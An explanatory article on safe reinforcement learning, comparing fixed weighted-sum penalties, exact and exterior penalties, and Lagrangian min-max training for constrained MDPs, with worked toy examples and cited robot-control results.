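# How safe reinforcement learning balances safety and stability against task reward: weighted sums, alternating updates and min-max training

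## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what has to be balanced?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent has a second objective, which is to limit some measure of harm, such as collisions or excess torque on a joint, or to keep a physical system stable. The two objectives usually conflict. The shortest path across a cluttered room is rarely the one with the fewest collisions, and a robot can avoid falling by staying still, but then it can't complete a task that requires movement.

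One common way to handle the conflict is to combine the objectives into a single reward. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this on an industrial benchmark, training a controller to track a setpoint while limiting resource consumption and equipment fatigue. The error term was about 4,900 and the consumption term about 400, so a plain sum failed. The tuned reward gives the error a weight of 1.0 and the other two terms 0.005 each. This formula doesn't set an acceptable level of fatigue, so the engineer has to check how much the trained controller produces and, if it is too much, change the 0.005 and train again. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025), which tests its method on heating, ventilation and humidity control, argues that designing such a reward takes thorough knowledge of the domain,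 and that tuning the weights by simulation takes a great deal of computation when the task needs many samples. In much of safe reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on the harm and asks for as much reward as that limit permits.

### The basic vocabulary

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state s, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action a, such as a set of motor torques. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent chooses its actions using a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor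 γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate reward.

Murphy's (2024) overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value function V(s) as the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Murphy also notes that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

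An agent without a model of its environment has to estimate these values from experience. It could run each episode to the end and average the returns, but returns vary a great deal from run to run. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects the estimate after every single step instead:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s′ is the next state and η is the learning rate. The lower variance comes with bias, because the target r + γV(s′) contains V(s′), which is itself an estimate. An error in one state's estimated value therefore spreads to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

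Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, in the direction that increases the expected return. Up to a constant, that direction is the average of A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) over the states and actions that the policy meets, so actions with a positive advantage become more likely. The natural policy gradient multiplies this direction by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the action probabilities. Murphy illustrates why this helps with two bell curves, where shifting the mean by a fixed amount barely alters a wide curve but changes a narrow one a lot. The distance between two sets of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much the behaviour has changed. Two widely used algorithms build on this idea. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) takes a natural-gradient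 step and shortens it until the new policy lies within a set distance of the old one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) simplifies this by clipping the ratio between new and old action probabilities.

An actor-critic method learns both a policy, called the actor, and a critic, which estimates the values that the policy gradient needs. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) describes the critic as doing prediction and the actor as doing control, and counts actor-critic methods among the earliest in the field, with examples from 1983. Murphy advises giving the critic a higher learning rate than the actor, or more updates, so that its estimates keep up with the current policy.

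Reinforcement learning methods also differ in which data they can learn from. On-policy methods such as PPO learn only from actions the current policy chose. Off-policy methods can learn from actions from any source, including human demonstrations and stored records of the agent's own past steps. This helps with safety because an off-policy learner can learn repeatedly from one recorded collision without causing another.

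### The constrained Markov decision process

Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost c(s, a) to the reward, for example 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in 1999, asks for the policy that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] is the expected discounted reward, J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] is the expected discounted cost, and d is the cost limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the general version, with any number of costs and a separate limit for each. A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and the theory assumes that at least one such policy exists.

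The designer chooses the limit d, which can vary widely. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of 10 and 25 for navigation tasks with simulated robots, and 25 and 400 for tasks that constrain velocity. It also repeats an observation from earlier benchmark work that once the cost is below the limit, lowering it further makes the system no safer. A constraint therefore differs from an ordinary second objective, where further improvement is always better.

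Some papers write the constraint as a lower limit on reward instead of an upper limit on cost. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses several rewards, maximises the value of the first, and requires the value of each of the others to reach a threshold θ. The two forms are equivalent if the second reward is −c and its threshold is −d, so a cost of at most 25 becomes a reward of at least −25.

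The definitions of value, action-value and advantage apply to the cost just as they do to the reward. If both use the same discount factor, the value of the combined signal r + λc equals the value of r plus λ times the value of c, for any number λ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this identity as one reason the expected-total-cost formulation is popular. A programmer can therefore train either one critic on the combined signal or separate critics for reward and cost. The identity holds for the true values, but learned estimates may not satisfy it exactly.

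When the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can solve a CMDP directly. Its variables are the occupancy measure x(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the problem is linear, and dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy. A robot that steers by camera has too many states for this and no table of transition probabilities, so problems like this require learning methods.

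### A two-action example

A cost limit can change which policy is best, as in a problem with one state and two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while the safe action gives 0 for both. The agent chooses once per episode, and the cost limit is 0.3.

A policy here is a single number p, the probability of taking the risky action. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and the expected cost is also p. The CMDP reduces to

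maximise p subject to p ≤ 0.3

and the answer is p = 0.3, with an expected reward of 0.3. Neither deterministic policy does as well. Always taking the risky action costs 1 and breaks the limit, while always taking the safe action earns nothing.

So the best policy has to randomise, which an unconstrained MDP never requires. The example has only one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomised optima with multiple constraints. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives another single-constraint case. An agent starts on the left with probability β and otherwise on the right, and only its first step counts. Starting on the right earns +1 under both the main reward and the constrained reward, whose average must not fall below zero. Moving from left to right earns +1 under the main reward but −1 under the constrained one, and staying on the left earns nothing under either.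 At β = 0.8, the best policy stays on the left with probability 0.75 and earns an average main reward of 0.4, twice that of the best feasible deterministic policy. At β = 0.6, the best policy stays with probability one third. The best behaviour in the left state therefore depends on how often the agent starts there, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every starting state.

Randomised policies can be hard to defend in practice. The post cites accountability and explainability, in fields such as autonomous driving, as reasons engineers might insist on a deterministic policy. That restriction would reduce the reward and make the problem harder to compute. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. If randomised policies are allowed, solving the linear program shows whether any policy meets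 the constraints.

### Total cost, every step, and stability

The optimal policy in the two-action example takes the risky action in 30% of episodes and incurs the full cost each time, so it meets the limit only on average. That may be acceptable when the cost represents battery drain, but clearly not when it represents hitting a pedestrian.

A stricter specification requires the cost to stay below the limit in every state the agent visits. If the limit of 0.3 applied to each step, it would rule out the risky action, and the best policy would earn 0. Kushwaha and colleagues list cases that need this kind of limit: a robot arm that can be irreversibly damaged the first time it exceeds a torque limit, a car that must keep a minimum distance, and a drone confined to an altitude corridor. They say such hard limits are challenging for learning and that engineers often enforce them with an external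 filter that overrides unsafe actions.

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, several of which lie between limiting the average total cost and limiting the cost at every step. One of them limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. This probability can never exceed the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so limiting expected undiscounted visits to 0.01 also keeps the risk at or below 1%. That limit can be stricter than necessary, because an episode with fifty unsafe steps adds fifty visits to the count. The average and every-step limits coincide when the cost is never negative and the limit is zero, because the expected total can then be zero only if the cost is zero at every step, apart from events of probability zero.

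Stability is a different kind of requirement, about where the system goes over time. A target state, such as an upright pendulum, is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it. It is asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it, and exponentially stable if the system's distance from it stays below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor per step. *A Novel Multi-Timescale Stability-Preserving Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Controller Framework for Adaptive Control* (2025) formulates its problem as maximising the task objective subject to a stability constraint, with one policy that sets goals every 10 to 100 steps and another that acts at every step.

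A limit on discounted cost does not guarantee stability. Suppose the cost is the distance from the target, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the distance grows by 0.5% per step. The distance then grows without bound, but because 0.99 × 1.005 is less than 1, the discounted total is only about 198 times the initial distance. The system can therefore meet any positive limit if it starts close enough to the target.

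*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) has the same difficulty in its proofs. An infinite sum of rewards needs a discount factor below 1 to stay finite, but discounting complicates the stability analysis. A policy that minimises long-run error may also overshoot early on, which violates exponential stability, so the paper's exponential-stability theorem requires a discount factor below a certain bound.

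A stable system can still behave unsafely before it settles. For example, a drone can converge on its hovering point but fly too close to a wall on the way.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Control theory has a standard tool for safety and another for stability. Each replaces a question about entire trajectories with an inequality that an engineer can check one step at a time.

A Lyapunov function proves stability. Write the system under a fixed policy as s_{t+1} = f(s_t), and place the target at s = 0, with f(0) = 0. A continuous function L is a Lyapunov function on a region around the target if

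- L(0) = 0,
- L(s) > 0 for every other state in the region, and
- L(f(s)) < L(s) for every other state in the region.

L falls at every step until the state reaches the target, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If f is also continuous, every trajectory that starts in a bounded level set {L ≤ k} inside the region stays in that set and converges to the target. For the system s_{t+1} = 0.9 s_t, the function L(s) = s² qualifies because it falls by 19% per step. In continuous time, the third condition becomes a negative time derivative. For noisy systems, the usual version requires L to decrease in expectation.

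It is tempting to use the critic as a Lyapunov function, because the expected future cost ought to fall as the system nears its target. Discounting spoils this. In a deterministic system the discounted cost value satisfies V(s) = c(s) + γV(s′), which rearranges to

V(s′) − V(s) = (1 − γ)V(s′) − c(s)

The value falls only where the immediate cost exceeds (1 − γ)V(s′). In the drifting system above it rises at every step.

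A barrier function proves that the system never leaves a safe set. Let h(s) be positive or zero on the safe set and negative outside it. The condition is

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) h(s_t), with 0 < α ≤ 1

for every state in the safe set. Applying it repeatedly gives h(s_t) ≥ (1 − α)^t h(s_0), which stays at or above zero if the system starts inside. The continuous-time version is dh/dt ≥ −αh. For a vehicle approaching a wall, h can be the remaining distance. With α = 0.2 a vehicle 10 metres away may close at most 2 metres in the next step, then at most 1.6, and it never reaches the wall. Unlike a Lyapunov function, then, a barrier function allows movement in the wrong direction as long as the movement slows down near the edge. A control barrier function is an h for which every safe state offers at least one action that satisfies the inequality, so a filter can always find a permissible substitute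 for a dangerous action.

Wachi and colleagues relate the every-step limit to both tools. If the cost is −h, where h is the barrier function, and the limit is 0, then "cost at most 0 at every step" means "h is never negative". The guarantee may be weaker in noisy systems. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses barrier functions to bound the probability of safety and deliberately permits a certain level of violation. It contrasts this approach with most constrained methods, which bound a total or average cost.

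Some authors flip the sign of h, so that negative values mark the safe set. A few safe reinforcement learning algorithms use a "logarithmic barrier", a penalty from interior-point optimisation that grows steeply as the expected total cost approaches d. Unlike a certificate function, it gives no guarantee about individual states. A certificate function's conditions prove something only if they hold throughout the region in question, so a neural network trained to satisfy them at sampled states is at first only a candidate certificate.

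### Three families of methods

Researchers use three families of methods to balance safety and stability against reward during training. A weighted-sum method fixes a weight in advance and maximises the reward minus that weight times the cost. A min-max method, also called "primal-dual" or "Lagrangian", maximises the same expression but learns the weight, the multiplier λ, raising it while the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. An alternating method learns no weight. It compares the estimated cost with the limit before each update, then takes a step to raise the reward if the limit holds or to lower the cost if it does not. All three can replace the cost with the amount by which a policy violates a Lyapunov or barrier condition.

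The literature uses "alternating" for two different procedures. In the first, the policy's own objective changes from step to step. Xu, Lang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, present an algorithm of this kind, which updates the policy "alternatingly" between improving the objective and satisfying the constraint. In the second, the policy always pursues reward minus weighted cost, and policy updates take turns with multiplier updates. *CRPO* also describes primal-dual algorithms as taking turns in this way. Spoor and colleagues write that dual gradient descent "alternates" between the policy and the multiplier, and Kushwaha and colleagues call this scheme "alternating optimization". Here "alternating method" refers only to the first procedure. Xu and colleagues call that procedure "primal", but the term is too broad because they also apply it to methods built on Lyapunov functions, safety layers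 and logarithmic barriers.

Alternating and min-max methods can push the same policy in opposite directions. Suppose the agent in the two-action example takes the risky action with probability p = 0.5, for an expected cost of 0.5 against a limit of 0.3. An alternating method lowers p at once. A min-max method whose multiplier is currently 0.2 scores the risky action at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the safe one at 0, so it raises p even though the policy is already over the limit. It lowers p only later, once the multiplier has grown enough to reverse the direction.

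## What can a fixed weighted sum achieve, and when does no weight work?

A weighted-sum method replaces the reward at every step with the penalised reward

r_λ(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a)

Because λ is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and transition probabilities, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it without modification.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, attribute the popularity of fixed weights across deep learning to this convenience. Training needs no extra variables, and each step takes about as much computation as it would without the penalty. They still think a fixed weight is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because the problem no longer includes the limit d. Writing the penalty as λ(J_c − d) doesn't change which policy scores best, because it adds the same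 constant, λd, to every policy's score.

### The trade-off curve

Each policy is a point on a graph with its expected cost J_c on the horizontal axis and its expected reward J_r on the vertical. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, consists of the policies that no other policy beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) works out the shape of the Pareto front for discounted MDPs with finitely many states and actions, assuming the agent has some chance of starting in every state. The achievable points form a convex polytope, and a deterministic policy achieves each corner. With two objectives, the front is a chain of straight segments between neighbouring corners, whose policies almost always differ in only one state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov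 Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same kind of polytope when the objectives are long-run averages.

Suppose a delivery robot's curve has three corners, with costs of 0, 10 and 30 and rewards of 0, 50 and 70. The slope of a segment is the extra reward the robot can earn per unit of extra cost, which is 5 on the first segment and 1 on the second. Convexity means that the slope can only fall as the cost rises, so the robot gains less reward per unit of extra cost on each later segment.

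With a fixed weight λ, each policy's score is J_r − λJ_c, its reward minus λ times its cost. At λ = 3 the three corners score 0, 20 and −20, so training should find the middle corner, which scores 20. The same corner scores highest at any other weight between 1 and 5. Above 5, the robot incurs no cost but earns no reward. Below 1, it takes the corner with a cost of 30.

If the cost limit is 25, the best policy lies on the second segment. The robot uses the riskiest policy in 75% of episodes and the middle one in the rest, for a cost of 25 and a reward of 65. Only λ = 1 gives this mixture the top score, and there it ties with every other policy on the segment. An engineer who gradually lowers the weight will see the cost jump from 10 straight to 30.

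### Weights that leave a tie

The two-action example has the same difficulty in its simplest form. The expected reward and expected cost both equal p, the probability of the risky action, and the limit is 0.3. The penalised score is

p − λp = (1 − λ)p

If λ is below 1, the best policy always takes the risky action, at a cost of 1. If λ is above 1, it never does, and it earns nothing. At λ = 1, every value of p scores zero, so p = 0.3 is optimal, but so are p = 0 and p = 1. Changing the limit to 0.6 would change the right answer to p = 0.6 but leave these scores unchanged.

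*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example. An agent moves among three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁, at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. The example uses undiscounted long-run average reward, and the policy depends only on the current location. The solution is to choose each available move with probability one half, so that the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

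A weighted sum gives the agent a reward of 1 per step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is every second step. That leaves only half its time for R₁ and R₂, which need a third each. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in R₁ forever. If λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it stays in R₂ forever. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every place gives the same reward, so the right policy is optimal, but so is every other policy. In that sense, the paper is correct that no linear combination of rewards induces the right policy.

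These ties arise because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy and a CMDP may not. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that every solution of the constrained problem also maximises the penalised reward at the best weight, λ*. So when every solution is randomised, some deterministic policy that is not a solution reaches the same maximum. They also restate an earlier theorem that constrained reinforcement learning has "zero duality gap", meaning that the best penalised score at λ*, once λ*d is added back, equals the best reward attainable within the limit. In the two-action example both are 0.3. We can therefore use λ* to calculate the best reward the limit permits, but maximising the penalised reward at λ* may not give a policy that solves the constrained problem unless only one policy attains that maximum.

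*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) reports that linear weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise. This is correct in the sense that each such policy maximises the weighted sum for some weight. But several policies can maximise the same weighted sum, and a training run returns only one of them, which may not be the one wanted.

### Policies that no weight favours

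When policies must be deterministic, sometimes no weight makes the best one even tie for the highest weighted sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* illustrates this with an agent that must choose a single action without randomising. For instance, suppose the cost limit is 5 and three actions have costs of 0, 5 and 10 and rewards of 0, 4 and 10. The second action is the best one within the limit, but it beats the first only if λ is below 0.8 and the third only if λ is above 1.2, so no weight selects it.

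In a continuous version from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below ε. The answer is x = arcsin(ε). Minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead gives x = π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for any c above 1, which uses none of the allowance. At c = 1 the two ends are equally good, and every point between them is worse. More generally, a weighted sum reaches only the parts of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, so it misses any part that is dented inwards.

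The curve for a finite MDP has no dents because randomising over whole policies fills them in. A neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent such mixtures of policies, so the curve for the policies it can represent may well have dents. Checking for a dent near the limit requires finding the curve there, which involves solving the constrained problem itself.

### Finding a usable weight

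If a good weight exists, the engineer still has to find it. The right value is the slope of the trade-off curve at the cost limit, which depends on the units of reward and cost and on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know.

Ramirez and colleagues measured how hard it is to find a good fixed weight on supervised classification tasks. When half of a network's parameters had to be zero, a bisection search took seven full training runs to find an acceptable weight. In another task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, 15 of them brought the average to 70%. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good fixed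 weight between 1 and 2.15. Still, choosing a fixed weight changes the problem being solved, unlike choosing a step size, which affects how well training solves it.

### The 2018 robot experiment

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor ran an early test of how well a weight transfers between tasks in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018). They trained six simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine with PPO, for a million steps per run, with the goal of keeping average motor torque below 25%. They compared four fixed weights with the weight learned by their min-max method. Each cell below gives the reward, with the average torque in brackets.

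| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 65.1 (37.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | 11.7 (2.4%) | 72.7 (24%) |
| Walker2d | 3364.1 (24.6%) | 3198.9 (28.4%) | 823.5 (13.6%) | 266.1 (17.8%) | 591.6 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2610.7 (31.5%) | 1768.2 (31.4%) | 865.9 (15.7%) | 329.4 (14.3%) | 1138.5 (26%) |
| Humanoid | 617.1 (28.6%) | 617.1 (28.1%) | 1151.8 (28.5%) | 119.4 (30.5%) | 606.1 (24.3%) |
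| HalfCheetah | 2989.5 (37.8%) | 2462.3 (40.8%) | −0.4 (13.87%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1547.1 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1313.1 (36.7%) | 1233.5 (35.9%) | 1012.2 (16.6%) | 957.2 (16.7%) | 1031.5 (15.2%) |

The same weight had very different effects across tasks. At λ = 0.1, Ant met the limit and kept 77% of the reward it earned without a penalty, HalfCheetah met the limit but earned no reward, and Humanoid exceeded the limit. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large fixed penalty can ruin training because an agent earns little reward at first. The penalty then dominates, and the agent may settle on a policy that only avoids cost.

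On Walker2d, fixed weights did better than the learned weight. With no penalty, the robot was already under the limit. With the learned weight, it ended slightly over the limit and earned less than a fifth as much reward. A fixed weight of λ = 0.1 also did better than the learned weight. The paper acknowledges the Walker2d result and calls the Hopper result unclear.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. HalfCheetah goes from 40.8% torque at λ = 0.00001 to no reward at λ = 0.1, and a usable weight may well lie in the gap of four orders of magnitude between them. Some of the results also look like failures of training. With exact optimisation, a heavier penalty should never increase the cost or the reward, yet Humanoid used more torque at λ = 100 than with no penalty, and earned nearly twice as much reward at λ = 0.1 as with no penalty. PPO had probably not found the best policy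 for those weights within a million steps.

### Steeper penalties

A linear penalty applies equally to every unit of cost, including the units that the limit allows. An exterior penalty applies only to the excess, max(0, J_c − d), which puts the limit back into the objective. Ramirez and colleagues exempt exterior penalties from their criticism because such penalties are a principled way to solve the constrained problem.

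The shape of the penalty matters. In the two-action example, a quadratic penalty gives the score

p − κ · max(0, p − 0.3)²

where κ is the penalty factor. For κ above about 0.7, the maximum is at p = 0.3 + 1/(2κ). The method now singles out one randomised policy, which no linear weight could do, but that policy is always slightly over the limit. It gives p = 0.4 at κ = 5 and p = 0.31 at κ = 50, and reaches 0.3 only as κ goes to infinity.

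Without the square, the score is p − κ · max(0, p − 0.3). If κ is above 1, the maximum is at exactly p = 0.3, because the score rises by 1 per unit of p up to the limit and falls by κ − 1 per unit beyond it. This is called an exact penalty. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a finite factor is enough for their policy updates if κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. In the two-action example, κ must be strictly larger, because at κ = 1 every p from 0.3 upwards gets the same score. The engineer therefore no longer has to match the slope of the curve exactly, since any κ safely above it works.

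However, penalizing only the excess cost means the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP, because the excess depends on the average cost over all episodes and no per-step reward can express it. P3O, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates J_c and trains a separate cost critic. The update follows the reward alone when the estimate is below the limit, and reward minus κ times cost when it is above. P3O also reuses data from the current policy to evaluate the next one. The worst-case error from this reuse grows in proportion to κ, so a very large κ is also unsafe. Zhang and colleagues either raise κ gradually up to a cap or rescale the advantages so that one value works across tasks.

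An exact penalty pushes equally hard whether the policy is slightly or far over the limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, argue that this makes recovery from large violations slow. Their method, EPO, uses

αF + (1 − α)F²

where F is the normalised excess. It sets α to 1 when F is at most 0.5, to 0 when F is above 1, and to 0.5 in between. The linear term is steeper near the limit and the quadratic term is steeper far from it, with the crossover at F = 0.5. On one navigation task, the combination did better than either term alone. EPO also smooths the kink at the limit by replacing max(0, F) with log(1 + e^F). That expression equals about 0.69 at the limit and stays positive below it, so in practice EPO also penalises policies that already comply.

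The smoothing may help to explain some later results. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested EPO among many other methods on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. EPO met the limit on eight tasks, but its cost on the five locomotion tasks was 11 to 19, well below the limit. It earned less reward than a standard min-max version of PPO on seven tasks, although the min-max version exceeded the limit on four of those. A logarithmic-barrier method, which needs a starting policy that already meets the limit, finished over the limit on eight tasks.

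Penalties can also target individual states or episodes, which keeps the problem an ordinary MDP. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) control a simulated bioreactor by subtracting the squared violation of each state limit from the reward at each step. Because a finite quadratic penalty still allows small violations, they also tighten every limit by a margin and adjust the margins through repeated simulation until the original limits hold with the required probability.

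*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises only the episodes that exceed the limit. It proves that a large enough finite penalty guarantees an expected cost within the limit. But the resulting policy may be far too cautious. In the two-action example, every risky episode costs 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.3, so a large penalty rules out the risky action. The policy then earns a reward of 0, when 0.3 was possible.

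### When a fixed weight is still sensible

A fixed weight suits a cost that has a price but no set limit. For example, if a factory pays for electricity by the unit and has no cap on consumption, the right λ is the price per unit. Ramirez and colleagues make a similar case for using fixed weights with soft preferences, where a hard limit would separate acceptable from unacceptable more sharply than the problem warrants.

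A fixed weight can also work when the agent must avoid the cost entirely and some policy does so. The best such policy is at the left-hand corner of the trade-off curve, and it is optimal for any weight greater than the slope of the first segment. In the two-action example with a limit of 0, every λ above 1 gives this policy. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) derives how large the penalty must be when certain states count as failures, and recommends the smallest sufficient penalty because a very large one can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems.

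With a limit between these extremes, a weighted sum loses little if a corner of the curve lies just inside the limit. If the delivery robot's limit had been 12 instead of 25, any weight between 1 and 5 would have given a reward of 50, against a best possible 52. The engineer can't know in advance whether a corner lies there, but a run with λ = 0 is an easy first check, because on a task like Walker2d it may show that no penalty is needed to meet the limit.

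## How do min-max methods learn the weight, and why do they need different speeds?

A min-max method trains the policy on the same penalised reward as a weighted-sum method, r − λc, but adjusts the weight λ during training. The engineer chooses the cost limit d, and the algorithm searches for the weight that makes the policy meet it.

### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

The search uses a function called the Lagrangian:

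L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training changes the policy to increase L and changes λ to decrease it. If a policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes L arbitrarily low. If a policy is within the limit, the lowest possible L is J_r, at λ = 0. The policy with the highest worst-case L is therefore the best feasible policy, which solves the CMDP.

The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a gradient step that decreases L is

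λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

With a limit of 25 and η = 0.01, a measured cost of 35 raises λ by 0.1 and a cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The method keeps λ at or above zero because a negative weight would reward the agent for causing harm.

### The dual function

For a given λ, the dual function D(λ) is the highest value of L that any policy reaches. It is never below the best reward attainable within the limit, since every feasible policy has L ≥ J_r. It is also convex, because each policy's L is a straight line in λ and D is the maximum of these lines.

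In the two-action example, D(λ) is 1 − 0.7λ when λ is below 1 and 0.3λ when it is above. Its minimum is 0.3, at λ = 1. For the delivery robot with a limit of 25, D(λ) is the largest of 25λ, 50 + 15λ and 70 − 5λ, which come from the three corner policies. Its minimum is 65, again at λ = 1. In both cases the minimum of D equals the best reward the limit allows.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero whenever rewards are bounded and some policy's cost is strictly below the limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. J_r is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, so the proof works with occupancy measures instead. The set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, so if we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, some policy has exactly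 that average. Its reward and cost are the averages of the original two policies' rewards and costs. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, and a standard theorem then implies that the duality gap is zero. For the same reason, a finite MDP's trade-off curve has no dents.

A neural network can't represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the resulting error. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total of ε in every state, the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε. Two occupancy measures can never differ by more than 2, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.02.

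The result can fail when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and must meet the limit under the worst case in some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Worst-case reward and cost are not linear functions of one occupancy measure, so the averaging step in the proof no longer works.

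### Why the right weight does not give the right policy

At λ*, the right policy may tie with many others. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give a condition that the right policy has to satisfy, complementary slackness:

λ*(J_c(π) − d) = 0

If the weight is positive, the policy must use its whole cost allowance. In the two-action example, this condition selects p = 0.3 from the tied values. But a program that only maximises L at λ = 1 won't necessarily satisfy it.

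Suppose the program keeps updating λ anyway, and always uses the best policy for the current value. While λ is below 1, the agent takes the risky action and λ rises by 0.7η each time. Once λ is above 1, the agent takes the safe action and λ falls by 0.3η each time. The rises and falls balance when the agent takes the risky action 30% of the time, so the long-run cost is 0.3, even though every policy it uses has p = 0 or p = 1.

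Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version for long-run averages. The actions taken meet the limits with probability one, and their average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far any single step's reward or cost can be from its threshold. With η = 0.1 and B = 0.7, as in the example, the shortfall is at most 0.025. The theorem gives no guarantee about the policy at the moment someone stops the process, so their method keeps updating λ after deployment. The policy receives λ as part of the state and is trained across many values of it. This suits a patrol robot that has to divide its time between regions, but is less suitable where a single episode at p = 1 does serious damage.

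### Three quantities at three speeds

The slope of D at λ is d − J_c, where J_c is the cost of the best policy for that λ. A multiplier update that uses this cost is therefore gradient descent on a convex function, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. But this requires a fully trained policy for every value of λ. Some algorithms train one each time, which takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues show that, in theory, one policy update per multiplier update gives the same convergence rate, though this rate applies to a mixture of all the policies produced during training.

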